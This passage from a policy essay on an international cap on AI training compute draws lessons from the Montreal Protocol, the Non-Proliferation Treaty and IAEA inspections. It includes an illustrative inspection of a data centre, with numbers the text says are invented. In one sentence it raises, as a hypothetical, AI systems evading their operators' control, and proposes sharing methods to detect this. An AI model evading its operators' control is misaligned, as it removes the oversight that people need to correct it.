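People may notice breaches that instruments miss. Pasechnik exposed the Soviet programme, and Saddam's son-in-law, who defected after a family quarrel, led inspectors to the parts of its programmes that Iraq was still hiding. Baker and colleagues propose interviews with staff and confidential channels through which employees could report breaches. Both methods need little new technology and could cover all four questions, but their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. A secret project with a few dozen carefully chosen members might produce no informant for years, so a government should not treat a lack of reports as proof of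 compliance.

### One month at a declared data centre

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s. The numbers in this example are invented, while the procedure follows Baker and colleagues and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The operator begins by declaring what the chips did over 30 days. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour:

| Declared activity | Chip-hours |
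|---|---|
| Answering users' questions | 10.08 million |
| Scientific computing | 2.16 million |
| Approved training runs | 0.72 million |
| Idle or under repair | 1.44 million |
| Total | 14.40 million |

Inspectors first compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and check the seals and cameras. All 20,000 chips are there. The inspectors then choose 60 pieces of the declared work at random and repeat them on the trusted computers. If one piece in 20 were false, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false piece. All 60 match, so the declared work probably took place.

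Next they look for work that the operator did not declare. The operator declared 12.96 million chip-hours of use, and power readings suggest 13.68 million, which leaves 0.72 million unexplained. This is only 5 per cent of the month's total, but at half their peak speed the chips could have made about 2.6 × 10^24 calculations in that time, more than two and a half times the draft cap.

The meters would have to be very accurate to rule out a breach. At this 20,000-chip site, 2 per cent of the month's chip-hours are enough to train a model at the cap. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.4 per cent would be enough. A run of 10^26 calculations would occupy the whole 20,000-chip site for almost two months, which would be obvious to an inspector with a power meter. A stricter cap may be safer in principle, but it requires measurements that nobody has yet shown to be possible at this scale.

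A gap in the figures does not by itself prove a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend a series of increasingly forceful responses, beginning with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation. Here the operator explains that technicians tested 2,500 replacement chips for ten days and recorded them as under repair, which would account for 0.6 million chip-hours. The inspectors check the repair logs against the camera recordings, interview the technicians separately and accept the explanation.

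The remaining 0.12 million chip-hours would allow about 4.3 × 10^23 calculations. That is less than half the cap on training a new model but more than four times the draft's limit on further training of an existing one. The inspectors therefore examine the network measurements. If the chips concerned exchanged little data, they were probably not training a model together. If real doubt remains, the draft requires the operator to switch off the hardware and inspectors to verify that it stays off.

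The other government receives the number of chips, the total hours and the finding, while the models, code and customers' data stay in the building. The inspectors also carry the unexplained hours forward to the next month, because three months with the same number would together exceed the cap.

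## Drawing in enough states: the Montreal Protocol

Inspectors can check only the states that have joined a treaty. If the United States and China capped their training runs, a developer could move its chips to a country outside the agreement, and every government that stayed out would benefit from the added safety without accepting any limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 faced both problems with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It overcame them well enough to become one of the few treaties that every state has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

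The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, foams, refrigerators and air conditioners. High in the atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, points out that the chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released. A state that cut its emissions therefore paid the full cost but shared the benefit with everyone, so each had a reason to leave the cutting to others, which economists call free riding.

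### What the clauses required

Under the original text (FCDO, 1990), the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Until then it bound nobody, so a government could ratify without fear of cutting back alone.

Members then had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, which governments could work out from the records of a few factories and customs offices. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so any CFCs it sold to them counted against its own allowance.

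Article 4 required parties to restrict imports from non-parties in stages. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties. They then had to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but later judged this impractical. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits. The 1997 *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* extended the trade rules, including an import ban, to methyl bromide, a pesticide.

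Developing countries could delay the cuts by ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. China and India still refused to join, because they would eventually have to pay for replacing chemicals that rich countries had released for decades. In June 1990, as Gallagher recounts, representatives of sixty countries met in London to renegotiate the treaty. They created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Both groups have the same number of seats on its executive committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

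Members negotiate the fund's budget every three years, and the latest round was difficult. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The protocol's technical panel estimated the need for the next three years at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. The Ozone Secretariat, which runs the protocol's meetings, calls this adequate, but the total is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. A state that joins a treaty for its payments has to trust that later governments will keep making them.

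The parties can also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. Under the 1987 rule, the states in that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption. In 1990 the parties replaced this test with separate majorities among developing and industrialised members. These adjustments bind every party after six months, including those that voted against them. The parties used this power in 1990 to turn the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

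The power to adjust limits by vote would suit a compute cap, which has to fall as algorithms improve. But neither the United States nor China is likely to let other states outvote it on its own AI industry. They might accept votes that tighten only other states' limits, while their own limits follow yearly cuts written into the treaty.

### When staying out stops paying

The economist Scott Barrett argues that trade measures made free riding worse for a country than joining. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports his view that climate negotiators can learn from the Montreal Protocol because it combined hard limits with a ban on trade with countries outside it.

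An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Ten identical states are deciding whether to control a chemical. The controls cost a state 6, and each state that adopts them gives all ten a benefit of 1 each. If all ten adopt them, each gains 10 at a cost of 6, so it is 4 better off. But a state that drops out saves 6 and loses only 1, whatever the others do.

Now suppose that members stop trading with non-members, and that each broken trade link costs the states at both ends 2. The table shows what one state gets, depending on how many of the other nine have joined:

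| Others that have joined | No trade ban: join | No trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −23 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | −14 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | −8 | −5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −5 | −6 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | −9 |

Without the ban, a state always does better by 5 if it stays out. With the ban, joining is better once six other states have joined, and the advantage grows with each new member. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which it is stable for every state to join but also stable for none to join.

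The condition for entry into force deals with the second possibility. If the treaty takes effect only after seven ratifications, the first few states lose no trade while they wait. Once it does, the remaining three are better off joining, and all ten end up with 4.

The members must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the example, each member loses 2 for every state it shuts out, so nine members facing one holdout might prefer to keep trading with it. With CFCs, members had their own reason to enforce the trade ban, because without it factories could have moved to non-parties and sold their products back, taking jobs from members and undoing their cuts. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to hold a climate treaty together may lack credibility and legitimacy.

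The history fits Barrett's argument but does not show how much the trade restrictions achieved on their own. China and India stayed out of the treaty despite those restrictions, and joined after the other parties had added a fund. The restrictions and the fund probably worked together, since the restrictions made it costly to stay out and the fund helped countries afford to join.

### Why CFCs were an easy case

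The United States had good reason to act even if nobody followed. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the costs and benefits of the protocol, which Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States carries it out alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

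Much of the benefit comes from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future, so the totals depend heavily on how economists value a life and discount the future. But the agency estimated the benefit of acting alone at 65 times the cost. Even if it had overstated the benefit fiftyfold, the most powerful state in the negotiations would still have gained by acting alone, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

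The industry was also small and willing to change. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of them. American producers backed international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not their foreign competitors. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, which were harder to make and more expensive, and the treaty created a market for them.

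A refrigerator with the new chemicals worked much like the old one for the buyer. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) used as replacements spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them as well. By October 2026 almost all parties had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023.

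The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had few of these advantages. Industrialised countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels, while developing countries accepted no limits. Kyoto too could enter into force only after enough states had joined. It needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised states that had produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. This threshold was low enough for Kyoto to take effect in 2005 without the United States, which had produced more than a third of the group's total. Kyoto set no trade penalty for staying out or leaving, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

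Sunstein's figures suggest why the United States stayed out of Kyoto. One estimate he cites put the cost to the country at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion. The second point matters more for AI. A limit on greenhouse gases affects almost every industry, whereas a limit on CFCs affected only a handful. As more companies depend on AI, a cap on it will increasingly resemble a limit on greenhouse gases, which is another reason to negotiate early.

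Barrett proposed addressing climate change through separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Negotiators on AI could likewise start with an agreement on advanced chips, where a few firms control supply, and leave research and the use of existing models for later.

### Catching an illegal producer

The protocol also had to deal with cheating by producers inside a member state. Production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. The most likely explanation was new production. Yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and the pattern of the measurements pointed to eastern Asia.

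The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies confirmed that they used CFC-11. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of how air moves, to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by the end of 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level. The parties never imposed trade penalties on China.

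The system worked, but slowly. Illegal emissions went on for about five years before scientists reported them, and took another year or so to subside. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but in Gan's example of an AI agreement, a cheat needs only 12 months to succeed. The ozone scientists also had the great advantage that they could detect the cheating without China's permission, because CFC-11 spreads through air that any country can sample. AI inspectors lack that advantage because a secret training run leaves nothing in the air to measure.

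Even for gases, the monitoring has gaps. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed why the atmosphere holds more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted a decision encouraging states to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, KT Press reports, and the ozone layer is recovering. The 2022 scientific assessment expected it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives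 a later estimate for the Antarctic, where researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica.

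The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because the parties assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that emissions from these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). An AI treaty would also have exemptions, such as for small training runs or medical models, and its drafters should require inspectors to measure what happens under them.

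### Chips as the price of staying out

Restricting trade in advanced chips is the obvious way to copy the Montreal trade measures. A few firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States control the steps in chip production that are hardest to replace. If their governments were parties, they could allow sales of AI chips, and the machines for making them, only to states that accepted the cap and registered every chip. As under Article 4, a non-party that obeyed the same rules and admitted inspectors could still buy them.

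This threat would be strong against most countries. A government in the Gulf or South-East Asia that wants large data centres has to import the chips, and it could not build its own chip industry for many years. But the suppliers would have to enforce the rule against their own commercial interest, because a chip company that turns away a buyer loses the sale, whereas DuPont could sell its customers a replacement for CFCs.

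American policy towards China shows how hard such a rule is to maintain. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted equipment too. In April 2025 the United States blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision within months. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. That income would make it harder for the United States to convince anyone that it was willing to stop the sales.

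The controls have still had a large effect. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so its manufacturers make AI chips with older equipment, at higher cost and with more defects. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. That is about 1 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, by Epoch AI's count. The estimate came from a government defending its own policy, and Chinese firms have expanded since, but the sixteen-to-one American advantage in computing power also suggests that the controls have had a large effect.

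This leverage will shrink as China's factories improve. Substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol by giving CFC users a way to comply, but a Chinese substitute for imported chips would let Beijing stay outside a treaty without losing much. Beijing can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need and whose refining China dominates. It announced sweeping controls on these exports in October 2025, then suspended them after Trump and Xi Jinping met that month.

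The Montreal trade bans ended for any state that joined, an essential feature that the present chip controls also lack. China faces the American controls whatever it does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to accept a limit. The United States could give it a reason by offering registered chips for civilian use, on condition that China keeps to the cap. But each chip supplied would also help China catch up sooner if the agreement collapsed. It would be safer to deliver the chips in small batches, to sites that inspectors already monitor, and to stop as soon as China refused an inspection.

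### Why the two leading powers need something more

States would give up more by restraining AI than they did by restraining CFCs. A state that forgoes the next generation of AI can keep using existing models, but these can't replace more capable ones, especially if a rival has them. The sums are also much larger. The Montreal Protocol's cost to the United States, spread over decades, comes to a little over $60 billion at today's prices, and Alibaba alone plans to invest nearly that much in AI. Alibaba's plan doesn't measure what a cap would cost, but it indicates how much one company expects to gain.

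An outsider also gains from its rivals' restraint in a way that no CFC producer did. Suppose that in the ten-state example an outsider gets an extra 1.5 from each member that holds back, because it moves ahead of that member. Staying out while all nine others join is now worth 4.5 instead of −9, and joining is still worth 4. The trade ban is as severe as before, but joining is now never the better choice, however many other states have joined.

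This extra gain exists only for a state that could take the lead, which today means the United States or China. Trade measures like the Montreal Protocol's can therefore keep other countries from undermining an agreement, but they are unlikely to bring either leading power into one. Each will need the other's verified restraint in return for its own.

The treaty should therefore name the United States, China and the governments that control the chip supply as states that must ratify it before it takes effect. If entry into force depended only on a share of the world's computing power, the treaty would repeat Kyoto's mistake, because the United States and its allies could probably pass a two-thirds threshold without China. The list of named states has to stay short. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not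 in force because several have not.

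## Making unequal obligations acceptable: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and China would enter an AI treaty with unequal capabilities, and almost every other state would enter far behind both. A limit that froze each state's capabilities at their existing level would preserve those inequalities. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states began signing in 1968, is openly unequal, yet it has 191 parties.

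### What each side gave

The NPT divides its members according to whether they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five did, and the treaty counts them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

| | The five recognised nuclear states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Keep them for now, and help nobody else get them | Never acquire them |
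| Inspections | Owe none under the treaty | Accept IAEA safeguards |
| Peaceful technology (Article IV) | Help to supply it | May develop it and receive help |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Negotiate towards it "in good faith" | Receive that promise |

Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets for disarmament. Article IV is weak because it permits so much. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, points out in Asterisk that a member may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes, and so come close to building a weapon without breaking any rule.

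Few of the states that mattered most joined the treaty early on. France, China, Argentina and Brazil stayed out until after the Cold War. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary but does not stop anyone from crossing it.

### Pressure from outside the text

Much of the treaty's effectiveness came from arrangements outside its text. The United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia on condition that they did without nuclear weapons of their own, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its allies. Protection alone was not always enough. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy's study of West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969, concludes that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally.

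In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, and exporting states drew up a list of nuclear items they would sell only under safeguards. The group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting to set guidelines for sensitive exports. The United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from states that had not ratified the treaty. Until then even the United States had been inconsistent about ratification. Henry Kissinger had secretly advised Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. The treaty's membership rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975.

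Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain how the bargain and the pressure depended on each other. The superpowers had to act together to force some states to comply, like a cartel disciplining its members. They could do this only because most states complied voluntarily in return for what the treaty offered. The superpowers also shared a motive, because the spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted their own alliances.

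### Fewer nuclear states than forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them now. The five additions are China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Kennedy's figure makes the record look better than it should. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study that named only eight states that might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had done so by that year. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. McNamara's list was therefore half right. He was less accurate about the years after 1973, when he expected many more states to build weapons as the cost fell.

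Forecasters at the time mostly assumed that a state able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build one. If that assumption was wrong, the forecasts exaggerated the danger and are a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. A later CIA forecast, which named ten potential nuclear states after India's test, has the same problem. Only three states have acquired weapons since: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea.

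According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty before its first nuclear test.

### Would the same states have abstained anyway?

Sceptics reply that states join because they do not want the bomb, so the treaty does not cause their restraint. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this is hard to settle. Some members never wanted a weapon, and membership changed nothing for them. Others wanted one but gave in to pressure from allies or to the offer of technology. In others, a later government wanted a weapon and found that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. All have reason to claim they were never interested, and researchers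 cannot tell them apart in the data.

Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then matched members with non-members that looked very similar. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

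Matching adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this problem and tested how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to reverse the direction of their result. They found that it would have to be quite strong.

Suppose that states wanting a bomb pursue one in one year out of five, and that other states never do. A treaty with no effect would still produce the two percentages if 33 per cent of the outsiders wanted a bomb but 6 per cent of the matched members did. A hidden difference that large between otherwise similar countries seems unlikely, though a smaller one could account for part of the result.

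Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all pursued secret nuclear work as members, which is also evidence against the sceptics' view that membership was simply a sign that a state had no interest in nuclear weapons. Inspections helped to expose some of these programmes, and other governments could then respond with sanctions or threats. CSIS concludes that the treaty probably reduced the spread of weapons, or at least made it harder to achieve and easier to stop.

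The selection objection also leaves out a benefit of sorting states. If Coe and Vaynman are right, even a treaty that only signed up states uninterested in nuclear weapons would help, because the superpowers could concentrate on the few states left. But their account also limits what can be inferred from the sixfold difference. Members had to consider the superpowers' readiness to punish violations as well as the treaty's text. An AI treaty that copied the NPT's articles without that pressure should not be expected to have the same effect.

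### The price of a promise without a date

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. Among the members, the lasting grievance is over disarmament. The recognised nuclear states have cut their arsenals greatly. By Robichaud's count, the United States and the Soviet Union together had 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* gives about 12,500 for all nine nuclear states. But the largest cuts came decades ago, New START has expired without a successor, and China is expanding its forces.

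Scheinman (2021) describes treaty members as divided into rigid camps over the nuclear powers' slow disarmament. Some see it as bad faith, and others as a consequence of relations between the great powers. They also disagree about whether it affects other states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. So far the grievance has made agreement harder but has not driven members out. North Korea, the only state to have withdrawn, left because it wanted nuclear weapons.

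Members review the treaty roughly every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on naming Iran, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The Iranians refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the text to a decision, which spared both governments from blocking it in public.

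The dispute with Iran drew attention away from what the nuclear states had already done to the text. The five disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators deleted or weakened, including:

- criticism of the expansion and modernisation of arsenals
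- a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first
- a successor to New START
- a halt to producing material for weapons
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely

Negotiators weakened even a proposed reporting duty. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, recounts that earlier drafts would have required the nuclear states to present national reports and discuss them in open session in every review cycle. The last draft required reports only in the next cycle, presented in private and without discussion. By the end, many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the text passed.

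Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, noted that every legal obligation remains in force, but warned the five nuclear states not to assume that others would meet their obligations if the five did not. Some observers argue that the treaty works well without an agreed document, since inspections continue as before. Elbahtimy rejects this as self-soothing, because the treaty also depends on its members' continuing willingness to invest in it. He is probably right about the long run, although three failures to agree on a document have not yet led any state to withdraw.

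The lesson for an AI treaty is that states should not be asked to accept restraint now in return for an undated promise. The treaty should specify how much the leading states will provide and by what date, so that other members can tell when it is overdue.

### Terms that the follower could accept

The NPT is a weak precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. It did not require any of the five recognised nuclear states to accept fewer weapons than another. China joined with far fewer than the United States and remained free to build more. At the 2026 conference, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo rejected an American proposal for arms control talks among all five. He argued that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others, and said that China had "no interest" in such attempts. Beijing could make the same argument against a freeze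 on AI while the United States has some sixteen times as much computing power as China.

A country that is behind can have good reason to accept a treaty that keeps it there. Japan agreed in 1922 to 60 per cent of the American battleship tonnage because the alternative was an American building programme it could not match. Similarly, if Beijing expected the gap in chips to widen, a limit that held the gap steady would be better for China than a race.

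The table uses Gan's formulas to estimate roughly how much strategic control the follower would need to expect under a limit. With less, it would either be tempted to cheat or refuse to pay for the monitoring that prevents cheating. As in the earlier example, the estimates assume that an unanswered breakout gives either state full strategic control, that monitoring costs what Gan assumes, and that each side has 12 months to respond.

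| Share of control that the follower expects from a race | Least it needs under a limit | Most that the leader can concede |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39% | 53% |
| 30% | 35% | 49% |
| 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 10% | 25% | 41% |

A freeze that preserved a 60 to 40 split would barely hold, and one that preserved a 70 to 30 split would fail. A concession of five points would save the second freeze, and the leader could accept that. The weaker the follower, the more the limit has to give it beyond what it expects from a race, because cheating is its best chance of a large gain. A shorter response window makes agreement harder. With a nine-month window, the workable range in the first row narrows to between 43 and 49 per cent, so a simple freeze fails there too.

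The percentages depend on Gan's illustrative inputs. They probably overstate what a follower needs, since a state that starts behind must overtake its rival before it can control anything. But they suggest that a modest improvement on the present balance could be enough for a follower, and that a confident leader might not accept full equality.

A common cap on training compute is the simplest way to provide that improvement. A freeze would hold each state where it is, but a cap would let both train up to the same level, so China could reach that level while the United States waited. The United States would keep its larger stock of chips and could still serve more users. Equal authority over inspections would also help, and would take little computing power from the leader. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs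 jointly.

The leader could also share technology that makes AI safer without making it more capable. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and each side was safer if the other had them. For AI, the leader might share methods for detecting that a system is evading its operators' control. Negotiators would have to choose carefully, because a technique that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful.

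If an AI treaty requires the leading country to give up more later, it should specify when. For example, it could raise China's permitted stock of chips by a fixed amount each year, as long as inspectors had full access. China would then have a measurable gain to lose by cheating, which Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never gave the states without nuclear weapons.

### What could buy the restraint of other states

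Most governments could accept a cap on frontier training without giving up much, because they have no prospect of reaching it. Their signatures would still be useful for the reason Coe and Vaynman give, which is that few states would then be left to persuade or coerce. The difficult cases are countries that already have capable developers, or enough money and electricity to attract them.

A common cap would be fairer to these countries than the NPT is to states without nuclear weapons, because the United States and China would obey the same limit as everyone else. The two powers would still have three advantages: models trained above the cap before it began, most of the world's chips and, in some drafts, a veto. Other governments will want something in return for accepting these advantages.

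Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, find that existing agreements attract members partly by sharing benefits. The IAEA helps states to use nuclear energy, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. An AI agreement could similarly share safe applications. Each possible offer has a drawback:

| Offer | What the recipient gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed remote use of leading models | Most of the civilian benefit without training its own | The supplier could cut off access, and the recipient could distil the model |
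| Registered chips for approved uses | Computing power on its own territory | The chips would help it to break out later |
| Help with safety tests and cyber defence | Protection from other people's AI | Knowledge of weaknesses also helps attackers |
| Seats on the governing body | A say in how the rules change | Decisions take longer |

Under the Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities abroad, which also brought the recipients closer to being able to build a bomb. Remote access to AI has a clear advantage here, because the model stays on the supplier's computers even when a hospital in Nairobi uses it over the internet. Distillation, which trains another model on the first one's answers, can still transfer some of its abilities, so the supplier would need to watch for the enormous numbers of questions this requires.

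A country that receives AI under a treaty has to worry about being cut off. American and Canadian threats to withhold nuclear supplies helped to win ratifications of the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 1974, and a government whose hospitals and tax offices depend on a foreign AI model would be exposed to the same pressure in any dispute. An AI treaty should therefore guarantee access to every member that complies, and draw on suppliers in more than one country, so that no single government can pressure a member by cutting off its access.

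Leading states could more easily offer other governments seats on a governing body. The IAEA's Board of Governors reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. This gives the leading states a secure place but not a majority. A similar board for AI would probably satisfy other governments better than one in which only Washington and Beijing had a say, even if its votes could not change the limits on those two powers.

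Some states will care more about security than about services. An ally might give up its own frontier programme if the United States promised to defend it against AI-enabled attacks. Sweden, which was on McNamara's list, has moved away from its long-standing neutrality since Russia invaded Ukraine, and has turned to an alliance for protection rather than building its own bomb. But such bargains can fail. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for economic and security assistance, and Russia invaded it anyway.

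Security guarantees also make it harder for the guarantor to restrain itself. Bell and colleagues (2023) describe how the United States urges nuclear restraint on others while keeping a large arsenal, partly to convince its allies that they need no nuclear weapons of their own. A promise to protect allies with AI would likewise give the United States a reason to keep the strongest systems while it was negotiating a limit on them with China. A verified cap on both countries' systems would ease the problem, because allies would then face a less capable threat.

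### How far the IAEA is a model

In 2023 OpenAI's founders wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The comparison works well for chips but poorly for models.

Nuclear inspectors can track weapons material because it is scarce and measurable. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a few kinds of plant can produce. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon. If someone removes that amount from a store, the accounts no longer balance. Advanced chips are similar because few factories make them and inspectors can count them.

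A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it, leave the original in place, and have the copy in another country within hours. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone who has a model can cheaply remove its safeguards through further training, and that many models only a generation behind the best are free to download. An agency could therefore account for chips and training runs, but once a run ended it would have to rely on the developer's security. Guarding the finished files and deciding who may hold them would require separate rules.

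The compute needed for a dangerous model also keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs.

Governments control nuclear weapons, but private firms built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. An AI treaty would therefore require states to pass laws giving inspectors access to those firms. Robichaud notes that there is no agreement on which AI activities are unsafe, whereas the IAEA knows what a reactor accident is and which activities could lead to a bomb. That disagreement would matter less under a cap on training compute.

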